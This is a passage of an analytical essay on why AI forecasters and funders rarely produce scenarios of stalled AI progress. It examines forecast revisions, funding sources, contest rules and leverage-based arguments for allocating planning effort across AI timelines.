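AI Futures Project welcomed Yitz's competing scenario in *AI 2027 media reactions criticism*, although Lifland told AXRP that the alternatives people submitted were less exciting than the team had hoped. The group also changed its forecasting model after outside critics found mistakes in it. One critical response, *Thoughts on AI 2027* on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, predicted slightly slower progress than AI 2027 but a crazier world.

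The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. By the time of the joint text, the group had moved its dates later because of events and a better model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier, after coding agents improved faster than expected.

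The table gives the median dates of two of the authors. The milestones differ, so not all rows are directly comparable. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI.

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
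|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Later in 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The group also checks its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measures they had chosen was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

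The group's largest recent mistake was excessive caution, which people who simply believed the most dramatic claims would not have shown. In December 2025 it moved its dates later, partly because it had come to expect less help from AI in research before coding was fully automated. By November 2026 it estimated from METR's findings that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of such a large effect had been less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

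Still, these revisions are about when a transformation will arrive. A group can move its dates back and forth many times without thinking much about what would happen if progress stopped, because a stall appears in its forecasts only as a small probability of a very late arrival.

### Telling honest expectation from groupthink

One way to check for groupthink is to compare what writers publish with the probabilities they state. If a group gives slow progress a 20% chance but never writes about it, the group must be choosing its subjects by something other than how likely it thinks they are.

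The AI Futures Project publishes its probabilities, which makes this comparison possible. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead gave a 20% chance that nobody would have built an automated coder by 2035, even if developers went as fast as technically possible. That 20% covers any stall that begins before full coding automation and lasts until 2035, and futures in which AI improves slowly throughout. None of the twelve blog posts the AI Futures Project published between December 2025 and early October 2026 is a stall scenario.

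This apparent mismatch may be due to chance, because most of the posts were forecasts or policy proposals and the group has written only two very large scenarios, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. If it had chosen the subject of each at random, with a 20% chance of picking a stall, there would have been a 64% chance that neither was about one. It would have to write 14 scenarios without a stall for the absence to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Since each one takes so long to write, this test is of little use for a single small group.

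Most groups that write AI scenarios don't state how likely they think each outcome is, so it is hard to compare their scenarios with their beliefs. The Centre for Future Generations made one of its ten endings a lasting stall. That share would match a belief that a stall has about a 10% chance, but without published likelihoods, nobody can tell whether its team thinks so. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed no deliberate slowdown, so they don't cover a halt imposed by governments.

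It also matters whether writers reach their views independently. In August Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of predicting when the automated coder would arrive gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. He had also set one input partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher he respects. Deferring to them led him to forecast slower progress, but it still makes two similar forecasts from this circle weaker evidence than two from strangers.

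The same caution applies to the rush of revisions in November. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's report on Anthropic from the AI Futures Project, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others, including many sceptics. A planner should count these revisions largely as one piece of evidence, because they rest heavily on a single report about one company. Their timing isn't a sign of groupthink, since people who see the same strong evidence ought to change their minds together.

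Writers could make their views easier to test by stating in advance what would persuade them that a stall had begun. A year without gains on tests that still included unsolved tasks would be a reasonable sign. If that happened and a group still published only takeoff scenarios, a sincere expectation of takeoff would no longer be a good explanation for its choice.

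## Who pays for scenarios, and what they want to know

Writing a long scenario takes months, and somebody has to pay the writers. If donors expect AI to transform the world, they may fund scenarios about that and leave scenarios of stalled progress to volunteers. This explains the scarcity only if funders give grants based on which futures they think matter and writers choose subjects that can attract a grant.

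Funders' statements and grant lists show what they believe and where their money goes, but it is much harder to show that a writer changed subject because of money. That would take a rejected proposal for a stall scenario, a grant agreement that ruled one out, or a writer who admits to having dropped the idea for that reason.

### Where the money comes from

The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. The fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It recommended $2,035,000 for the group in 2025, the largest grant listed in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Private donors gave another $3.05 million, according to the group's appeal on the donation site Manifund.

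These grants came after *AI 2027* had drawn about a million visitors, so they can't explain why the team chose its subject. In 2021, Kokotajlo had promised a sequel to his first scenario. The grants do help explain how the team could keep working and hire.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which wrote "Plateau", has a wider mix of supporters. The Dreamery and Tanka foundations cover its basic costs for its first five years, according to CFG's *Our funding*. Others pay for particular programmes, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and ACX Grants, which is run by Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. CFG doesn't say which programmes these supporters fund, so they may not have funded the scenarios. Still, the most detailed stall scenario came from an organisation that takes money from AI safety donors. Having its basic costs covered may have helped CFG, since its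 writers didn't have to persuade a donor to fund each scenario.

Forethought, where Davidson works, planned research for 2026 on AI-enabled coups, space governance and making deals with AI systems. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) adds that Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, both recommend it to donors. Forethought prepares for superintelligence, so it would be unlikely to choose a stall as a subject even without pressure from donors.

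Forethought's budget also gives a rough idea of what a stall scenario might cost, and suggests that donors could easily afford one if they wanted one. The smaller version of its 2026 budget is $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, or roughly $320,000 each. At that rate, six months of one person's work on a scenario would cost about $160,000, less than a tenth of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the AI Futures Project in one round.

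The funders of AI scenarios already pay for much of the research that a detailed scenario of stalled progress would need. Epoch AI, a research group, studies what might limit the growth of AI, including shortages of data. Its *Our funding* lists about $48 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, almost half of it from October 2026.

### How funders' expectations affect their grants

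Coefficient Giving now expects advanced AI sooner than it once did, and has responded by putting more effort into creating new organisations itself, a member of its staff explains in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Staff identify a gap, recruit a founder and help the new project start quickly. Examples include a scorecard for AI companies and better technology for checking compliance with agreements.

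This approach gives the funder's view of the future more influence, because nobody outside has to propose anything. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026, and the organisation moved staff time from it to gaps it considers critical for navigating transformative AI. To fund a stall scenario this way, someone on the staff would have to see the lack of one as such a gap.

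Claire Zabel leads a Coefficient Giving team for projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI arrives soon, according to the organisation's page *Claire Zabel*. Moritz von Knebel joined the team as chief of staff and Rohan Subramani as a senior programme associate in May 2026. Having a separate team for short timelines suggests that colleagues elsewhere in the organisation still plan for longer ones, but a long wait for transformative AI is not the same as a stall in progress.

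The same expectation appears in global health funding. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call from Coefficient Giving, which expects to spend $10–30 million on health and wellbeing "in an Era of Transformative AI", with particular attention to poorer countries. Health ministries in those countries would also need to know what to do if AI stopped improving after they had reorganised clinics around it.

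The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is a better test of whether a grant depends on who assesses it, because three panels considered the same applicants. Each panel member estimated how much good extra money would do at each organisation, and Tallinn decided how far to defer to each member. The Main Track recommended $1.53 million for the AI Futures Project, the Freedom Track recommended $361,000, and the Fairness Track, which looks for ways AI can empower disadvantaged people, recommended nothing. Another $144,000 came from an average of all the assessors' views.

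The Fairness panel had money to spare, since it recommended $1.8 million in total and had expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million. Its members may have assumed that others would support the group. Still, the split suggests that a funder who chose different assessors would get different scenarios.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29 million of its $34.33 million, or 86%, to AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). For 2026 it added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to reach groups it had not supported before. The new rounds widen the range of causes but don't bring in other views about where AI is heading. Even in the climate round, the fund is particularly interested in uses of AI.

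### Selection without instructions

A funder can shape what people write by choosing whom to support, without telling anyone what to say. The AI Futures Project seems to be an example. It describes a donation as a bet on its team and its general kind of work, and doesn't promise specific activities. In 2025 it put the chance that new endings for *AI 2027* would become a priority later that year at 25–50%, and it was especially keen on an ending with longer timelines. That ending would have shown readers that the team wasn't confident of AGI by 2027.

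These terms did not prevent the team from writing a scenario of stalled progress. It chose to write *AI 2040* and a series of forecasts, and its own priorities explain that choice better than any funding condition. Not all of its donors share its expectations. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a small donation although he found the scenario's progress "substantially faster than I predict". He considered this kind of writing valuable and wanted more of it.

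Some funders also accept ideas they didn't ask for. EA Funds launched its Transformative AI Fund in 2026 partly because so much early funding starts from a funder's view of what should exist. The fund takes applications from anyone, supports forecasting, and usually gives less than $150,000. That amount would nearly cover the six months of work costed above. Coefficient Giving has a similar call, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which covers forecasting and the economics of AI. The organisation has also paid for blog posts, podcasts and videos.

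Someone writing a stall scenario could apply to either, but would have to explain why a programme named after transformative AI should fund a scenario without it. One good reason is that safety organisations would need plans for a stall too. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this. Funders generally publish the grants they make but not the proposals they reject, so public grant lists don't show whether they turned down stall proposals or never received any.

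There is good evidence that donors' expectations influence which organisations grow, but no direct evidence that money has kept a particular stall scenario from appearing. *Slopworld 2035* comes closest to testimony, but it gives only an impression that sceptics have little incentive to write in depth and doesn't describe a rejected grant.

### Contests that require advanced AI

Contest rules are the most visible example of funders deciding what a scenario contains. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* required entries to be set in 2045, in a world where AGI has existed for at least five years and AI is transforming one sector after another. The world could not be dystopian or have gone through a major war or other global catastrophe. The institute wanted to counter the gloomy futures common in the media, so its rules excluded an AI takeover as well as a stall.

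The rules also required the kind of detail that stall scenarios lack. Entrants had to fill in a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for every year. They lost marks for leaving years out, and the institute disqualified anyone who covered fewer than ten years. Entrants also had to write two accounts of a day in somebody's life. The contest offered up to $100,000 in prizes and attracted 352 people from 44 countries.

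CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that researchers from two Cambridge centres, which study existential risk and the future of intelligence, won second prize in the contest. Their entry shows that a modest prize can get experts to work out a future that someone else has specified. It doesn't show that the contest displaced a stall scenario, because the researchers might never have considered writing one.

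The Future of Life Institute ran another contest in 2024 for creative work explaining the risks of superintelligence. *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) lists a grand prize of $20,000, five prizes of $10,000 each, and more than 180 submissions. Together, the two contests drew over 320 entries for at most $170,000 in prizes. A contest that kept the first contest's yearly timeline but replaced AGI with a ceiling on AI's abilities would cost no more.

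### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

The best evidence against the funding explanation is that two major funders have offered money to people who could prove them wrong. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, listed three ways the fund might be mistaken, including that its whole focus on AI was "a misguided sideshow".

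The fund published its current estimates and offered the largest prizes for arguments that changed them substantially. The estimates were Beckstead's own, not an official position.

| Claim | Current estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

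Someone who persuaded the fund that AI would stall for decades could therefore have won $1.5 million. The fund also offered $200,000 for the best critique of any of its positions, even if the critique didn't move its estimate far enough to win a larger prize. Because entrants might not trust the fund to judge criticism of itself, a panel of accomplished forecasters would review some entries and could trigger extra awards.

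The estimates fit poorly with the view that funders ignore futures they consider unlikely to matter. Beckstead gave a 40% chance that AGI would not arrive this century, and listed stagnation in technology or hardware among the possible reasons. AI was still one of the fund's top priorities because the stakes seemed enormous, and the fund didn't need to be sure that AGI was coming.

FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 for essays on the chance of AGI by 2043, or on the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Open Philanthropy accepted work published since the Future Fund's announcement, so that people who had started writing for the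 first contest could enter the second.

The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners:

- **$50,000 each:** Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets weren't expecting advanced AI within 30 years, and Quintin Pope, who disputed an argument from evolution about AI suddenly escaping control.
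- **$37,500 each:** David Wheaton, who put the chance of AI becoming deceptive by default below 1%, and Zach Freitas-Groff, who estimated the risk of catastrophe from comparable past cases.
- **$25,000 each:** Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Alex Bates, who examined how uncertainty in the inputs affects estimates of AI risk.

Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute another $75,000 for a tournament on existential risks, and considered the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research. Challenging a funder's assumptions evidently didn't keep Freitas-Groff out of AI philanthropy. He now works on AI grants at Longview, according to Forethought's *Donate*, where he recommends Forethought to donors.

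The judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays, and Schukraft accepts that another panel might reasonably have chosen different ones. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", an entry closer to a stall scenario, is in the forum collection *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) but did not win. Most of the winning essays are about whether AI would be dangerous, and only the one on financial markets is mainly about when it would arrive.

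The funders of both contests asked for reasons to change a probability. An essay could win by showing that AGI was unlikely before 2043 without describing a single event in 2035. This may help explain why sceptics have produced so many arguments for a plateau and so few descriptions of the world during one. The Future of Life Institute did pay for dated events and figures, but only in scenarios that included AGI. The other two funders didn't ask for a story, though they welcomed doubt about AGI.

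### What companies and their critics gain

Most of the scenario writers discussed here don't depend on companies for funding. CFG accepts no primary funding from corporations, and the AI Futures Project relies on donations. But companies influence what everybody reads about AI, and those that build it need investors to expect progress.

CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* reports that, as of early 2025, OpenAI had projected revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024, reinvested all of it and raised much more. By some estimates, it would spend more cash than it received until 2029. A company in that position can hardly publish a detailed scenario in which its next model disappoints customers. Others also benefit from excitement about AI, and people CFG interviewed complained of companies and charities that adopt the AI label when AI isn't central to their work.

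Nick Potkalitsky argued in a December 2024 essay for Persuasion, *Will Artificial Intelligence Hit a Wall?*, that the industry had attracted investment by presenting every limit as temporary. He thought progress had already reached a plateau, which the models of 2025 and 2026 disproved. His point about incentives doesn't depend on that mistake, since companies gain from optimism whether or not it is justified.

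Epoch AI has closer links to industry than the scenario groups do. It has done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and for investors such as Bridgewater and Sequoia, though it insists on editorial independence. It also holds some AI and chip shares, reasoning that gains on them would give it more money in the futures where its work matters most. In a crash, the shares would lose value just as people wanted to know why progress had stopped.

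Some people would benefit from a bust. An investor who bets against AI companies makes money if their shares fall, and a critic who predicts the fall may gain readers. Neither has much use for a full stall scenario. The investor needs to know roughly when prices will drop, and has little reason to care how hospitals manage with ageing AI systems four years later. An investor with a convincing stall scenario might also prefer to trade on it before publishing it. The critic can reach readers with an essay like Potkalitsky's, which ends when companies must choose between exaggeration and honesty.

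### Institutions that study losses

Financial authorities have a reason to examine a bust even when they don't expect one. In a stress test, a central bank sets out a severe path for share prices, property prices, unemployment and interest rates over several years. Commercial banks then estimate their losses and whether they would have enough capital to keep lending.

A funder's job determines the subject of the scenarios it pays for. A bank supervisor's job requires preparing for more than the most likely future, whereas a charity set up to make superintelligence safe can ignore the possibility of a stall in AI progress for years without anyone complaining.

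A stress test built around AI could supply the crash figures missing from "A Bright Winter". But it would treat the disappointment as an external shock, so the supervisor wouldn't need to decide whether models had run out of data or investors had lost patience, how capable AI was when it stopped improving, or how governments responded. Those questions matter a great deal to a health ministry or a school system, but a bank's losses could be the same under several different answers.

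CFG made the opposite choice in its study of hype, concentrating on whether AI could transform society and setting aside narrower questions such as whether particular start-ups are overvalued. That is reasonable for a think tank that advises on technology policy, as concentrating on lenders is for a central bank. But a full stall scenario needs both kinds of knowledge, and neither institution has an obvious reason to pay for the other's half of the research.

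## The argument that stalled worlds deserve less planning

A funder could think a stall fairly likely and still decline to pay for a scenario about one, because planning for it might do little good. People who work on AI risk often reason this way when deciding which arrival dates for powerful AI to prepare for. They multiply the probability of each future by their leverage in it, meaning how much good an hour of work would do there, and put most of their effort where the product is highest.

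The argument can work even if a stall is quite probable. Suppose a stall and a rapid takeoff were equally likely, but an hour of work did five times as much good in the takeoff. A planner should then spend most, perhaps all, of their hours on the takeoff. There are also good reasons to expect planning to do less good in a stall. AI that stops well short of human ability can't seize power, so planners have less harm to prevent. Governments have years to notice and correct their mistakes. More people also turn to the remaining problems as time passes, so each planner matters less.

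### The case for preparing for early arrival

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, presented much of this argument in a reply to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who had urged people to plan for a wide range of AI arrival dates. Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had time to work on its risks, and less will have changed, so plans made today are more likely to fit. Greenblatt also considers early arrival riskier and expects people to think more practically about events that are close.

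Greenblatt added that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI arrives late, and that the reverse is less often true. This suggests that planners lose little by ignoring stalls, but he was comparing worlds where powerful AI arrives early with worlds where it arrives late. A method for controlling superhuman AI would still be useful if such AI arrived ten years late, but would lose most of its value if such AI never arrived.

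In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney adds the argument from option value. People who prepare for early arrival have time to make a new plan if they turn out to be wrong, unlike people who prepare for late arrival. A stall would leave more time than almost any other future, so this may be the best reason to put off planning for one.

Another of Delaney's considerations depends on how dangerous a planner thinks AI is. If AI will probably turn out fine, most of the remaining danger comes from AI arriving unusually early, before anyone has had time to prepare. But someone who thinks AI will almost certainly be disastrous should focus on the futures in which people survive, and AI probably arrives later in those. Delaney refers to a logistic success curve, on which effort matters most when the odds are about even. On such a curve, work that raises a 50% chance of survival by 2.5 percentage points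 would raise a 1% chance by only about 0.1 points. Extreme pessimists might therefore be able to make more difference in a stalled world than in a takeoff, although they rarely write about stalls.

Delaney lists other reasons to plan for later dates: many people in the field are young and will have more influence in ten years, some international agreements need many steps in sequence, and a later American administration may be more open to regulating AI. On balance, Delaney leans slightly towards short timelines and suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile, an arrival date earlier than about 70% of the possibilities.

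### How leverage changes the numbers

Greenblatt's estimates show how much the leverage adjustment can matter. According to *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), he endorsed a rough distribution of when the most important decisions about AI will happen, with 40% of their importance falling after 2036. That is a large share given that he also reportedly sees a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by March 2031.

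The 40% doesn't mean a 40% chance of late arrival, let alone of a stall. If AI arrives early and people keep control of it, they will still have to decide how to use it, and they may make some of those decisions after 2036.

Coefficient Giving's tlevin then adjusts these figures for leverage, counting work aimed at the years before 2029 three times as much as work aimed at 2029–2036, and work aimed at later years a third as much.

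| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The post's example is a student who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make the student 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036 and have no effect after that. Without the multipliers, going straight to work covers 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of decision importance. Taking the degree loses the first 15 points but multiplies the other 45 by 1.4, for a total of 63, so the degree is just worth it. If the years before 2029 count triple, the total for going straight to work rises to 90, while the total for the degree stays at 63.

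One uncertain number thus reverses the decision. The multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong", tlevin warns, because they come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. Work aimed at the years after 2036 would get a share of 31% instead of 13% if it counted as much as work aimed at 2029–2036.

An older model had the same weakness. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work for AI arriving within 20 years with work for AI arriving in the following 50. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort should add roughly the same chance of solving it. The value of one more hour is therefore inversely proportional to the total work the problem will eventually receive.

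Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave rough estimates for the model. In their median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, and present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival. They also expected the late problem to receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra hour on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one on late arrival, even though early arrival was much less likely.

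Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that extra work now attracts more work later and the field keeps growing exponentially. In that case, the value of extra work depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. The researchers' estimates of the ratio of total future work ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value, with a weak case for doing more on early arrival.

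### Forethought's counterargument

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought, argues that the usual case for focusing on short timelines leaves out half of the calculation. They compare short, medium and long timelines, in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045 respectively, and set aside how likely each one is.

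Let S be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and V the value of the future if people avoid one. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a forum copy of the note with footnotes, measures V on a scale from 0, the value of a future after a takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is then S × V, and people can raise it in two ways:

- They can reduce the risk of a takeover, which the note calls takeover impact. Raising S by ΔS adds ΔS × V.
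- They can improve the future that follows if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a coup that uses AI. The note calls this trajectory impact, and raising V by ΔV adds S × ΔV.

People who argue for focusing on short timelines usually consider only ΔS, the amount by which people can reduce the risk of AI takeover. Forethought agrees that ΔS is probably larger if AI arrives soon, since the danger is greater and fewer others are working on it. But preventing a takeover does more good if the future that follows is better, and the value of that future, V, may also depend on when AI arrives.

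In the appendix, MacAskill and Taylor each estimate V for all three dates by multiplying four probabilities, and the last row gives the products. Each probability assumes that people have avoided a takeover and all the failures in the rows above it. Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all of the world's resources. Good enough values are those that would lead to a near-best future after enough reflection.

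| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Empowering good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
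| Value of the future (product) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's reasoning about concentrated power shows why the middle date comes out best. If AI research becomes automated in 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can resist it, and China a 10% chance. An American lead would bring a 22% risk of extreme concentration of power and a Chinese lead a 50% risk. The total risk is 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%, or about 24%. By 2045 an American lead is much safer, at 7%, because slower change makes a coup harder. But China's chance of leading has risen to 50%, which brings the total back up to about 27%. (Taylor rounds this down slightly in the table.)

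Forethought concludes that the future is worth 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55–90% more than on long ones. The note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but the four probabilities multiply to about 0.157, so the second range should be roughly 60–75%, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

MacAskill and Taylor disagree much more about how good the future will be than about which date is best. Taylor's estimates are around four times as high, mainly because MacAskill doubts that people with good enough values will hold power. Their agreement on 2035 is only modest evidence for that date, because they worked together and one of MacAskill's considerations came from Taylor. Both describe their figures as rough and say they could easily have ranked short timelines first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day.

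On these estimates, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should prefer to work on the 2027 case only if they could cut risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to do this. Funders may not, because money is hard to spend well in a hurry. The philanthropic movement behind much of this work has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that pace it would be two to six times as large after eight years. By then, funders might also be able to hire large numbers of AI workers.

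Forethought therefore recommends that people who want to reduce takeover risk focus on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work at the near end and funding at the far end. For improving the future in other ways, it recommends focusing on timelines of ten years or more, since S is probably higher then. It is unsure whether ΔV would be higher too, because people would understand the problems better by then, but the AI safety community might have lost its present influence over the leading companies.

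In his reply to Ord later that year, Greenblatt was most sympathetic to this counterargument but didn't accept it. He doubted both that much of the field's work should go to improving futures in which no takeover happens and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines.

The note compares arrival dates and doesn't cover stalls as such. Its 2035 case allows for a brief "AI winter" after current methods reach their limits, but AI then recovers and automates its own research. A stall from 2028 to the late 2030s would fit between the medium and long cases, but the comparison has no case for a permanent stall.

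The formula still applies to a stalled world. If AI stops below the level at which it could take over, S is close to 1 and people can gain almost nothing by raising it. This is the best argument for ignoring stalled worlds, but it covers only takeover impact. Trajectory impact is S × ΔV, so an improvement loses 30% of its value in a world with a 30% risk of takeover but almost none in a stalled world. Leverage in a stalled world therefore depends mostly on how much people could improve that world, and nobody in this debate has estimated that.

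### Dividing 1,000 person-years

Stalled worlds may still deserve some attention even if leverage in them is low. The right amount depends on how quickly extra effort becomes less useful. For example, a field might have 1,000 person-years of work to divide among short-timeline, medium-timeline and stalled worlds. The probabilities and leverage in the table are invented.

| | Short | Medium | Stalled |
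|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Leverage | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability × leverage | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Person-years with logarithmic returns | 658 | 316 | 26 |
| Person-years with square-root returns | 812 | 187 | 1.3 |
| Person-years with linear returns | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each possible world has a weight w, equal to its probability times its leverage, and receives x person-years of work. The field's goal is to maximize the sum of w × f(x) across worlds, where f describes how results grow with effort. In the best division, one more person-year must add the same expected good in every world that gets any work. Otherwise, the field could do better by moving someone to a world where their work would add more.

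With logarithmic returns, f(x) = ln x, and each doubling of effort adds the same amount. One more person-year adds w/x. For this to be equal across scenarios, x must be proportional to w. The stall's w is 0.02 out of a total of 0.76, so it gets 2.6% of the effort, or 26 person-years.

With square-root returns, f(x) = √x, doubling the effort brings about 41% more results. One more person-year on a scenario with weight w adds w/(2√x). The best split makes this gain equal across scenarios, so x has to be proportional to w². Squaring the weights makes the shares of low-weight scenarios much smaller. The stall's squared weight is 0.0004 out of a total of 0.308, so it gets 0.13% of the effort, or 1.3 person-years.

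With linear returns, every person-year adds w however many people are already at work. The short-timeline world has the largest w and gets everything.

Cotton-Barratt's reasoning favours the logarithm for problems of unknown difficulty. But the logarithm guarantees that every world gets some work, because it makes the first hour of work infinitely valuable. If the value of extra work instead started at a finite level and fell to half that level after 30 person-years in each world, as with f(x) = ln(1 + x/30), the stalled world would get nothing.

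A modest scenario would take half a person-year, based on the earlier estimate of six months' work for one person. The logarithmic share could cover about 50 of these and the square-root share two, although each share would also have to cover other work on stalled worlds. A scenario as elaborate as *AI 2027*, which occupied a small team for more than half a year, would probably use up the whole square-root share. The leverage argument thus justifies much less work on stalls than on takeoffs, but most versions of it leave room for a few detailed scenarios.

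The size of the planning group also matters. For a group of ten people working for one year, 2.6% is about three months of one person's time, and 0.13% is about three working days. A small organisation that followed the argument might never write a stall scenario, even if a field of a hundred such organisations should have several.

### Leverage in a world nobody has described

These results depend heavily on the figure of 0.2 for leverage in a stall, and real estimates have little more support. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that AI might not arrive within 70 years but left that possibility out of the model because "current work is likely less important" in that case. tlevin's last period combines stalls with late arrivals and with decisions that people make long after an early arrival. In all three of Forethought's cases, AI eventually automates its own research. None of these authors describes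 a stalled world and asks what a planner could do in it.

The argument is partly circular. Planners decide not to work out what a stall would be like because they think their effort would matter little in a stalled world, but they can't judge that well until somebody has worked it out.

The lack of scenarios can also lower estimates of how much planning for stalled worlds would achieve. Delaney counts predictability in favour of planning for short timelines, and finds it less clear what people should do now if AI arrives by some new method after a deep AI winter. Much of that uncertainty is unavoidable, but some of it exists because so few people have tried to describe what would happen to companies, laws and research groups during such a winter. People will struggle to think of useful ways to prepare for a future nobody has described, so it will seem to offer little leverage.

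MacAskill and Taylor's experience suggests that even a crude attempt can change such judgements. They had thought the future would probably be more valuable on longer timelines, because a sudden arrival seemed so chaotic. After writing down 24 probabilities, they realised they had underestimated how much China's chance of leading would grow with time. They ended up ranking long timelines below medium ones, and perhaps below short ones too. Analysing a stall in the same way might change judgements about it just as much, in either direction.

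The argument is circular, but that doesn't show that leverage in a stall is high. Planners can't investigate every future, and it's normal to use a rough guess to decide which ones to skip. But the guess is a poor basis for skipping one if it would be easy to check and a mistake would do a lot of harm.

Suppose someone studied the stalled world in the worked example and found that leverage there was 1 instead of 0.2. The stall's share would rise from 26 person-years to 119 with logarithmic returns, and from 1.3 to 31 with square-root returns. In the logarithmic case, reallocating people to match the new shares would do as much good as adding about 96 person-years to the field. Even a 1% chance of such a finding would therefore be worth about one person-year, twice the work needed to write a modest scenario. This assumes that a scenario can reveal the true leverage, and a badly written one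 might only make a stall feel more important.

Leverage also depends on who is planning. These sources are about reducing the risks from AI or improving the long-term future, but a health ministry has other aims. It may have almost no influence over a race between two companies to build superintelligence, but in a stalled world its budgets and rules would still largely determine how hospitals use AI. The ministry could therefore accept every step of the leverage argument and conclude that stalled worlds deserve more of its planning.

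### One person's choice and a whole field's

The arguments for short timelines are mostly about what one person should work on. One person is too small a part of the field for their work to change the returns much, so it makes sense for them to choose whatever does the most good at the margin. But if thousands of people make the same calculation from the same estimates, they will all choose to work on the same future, including those who would have done more good working on another.

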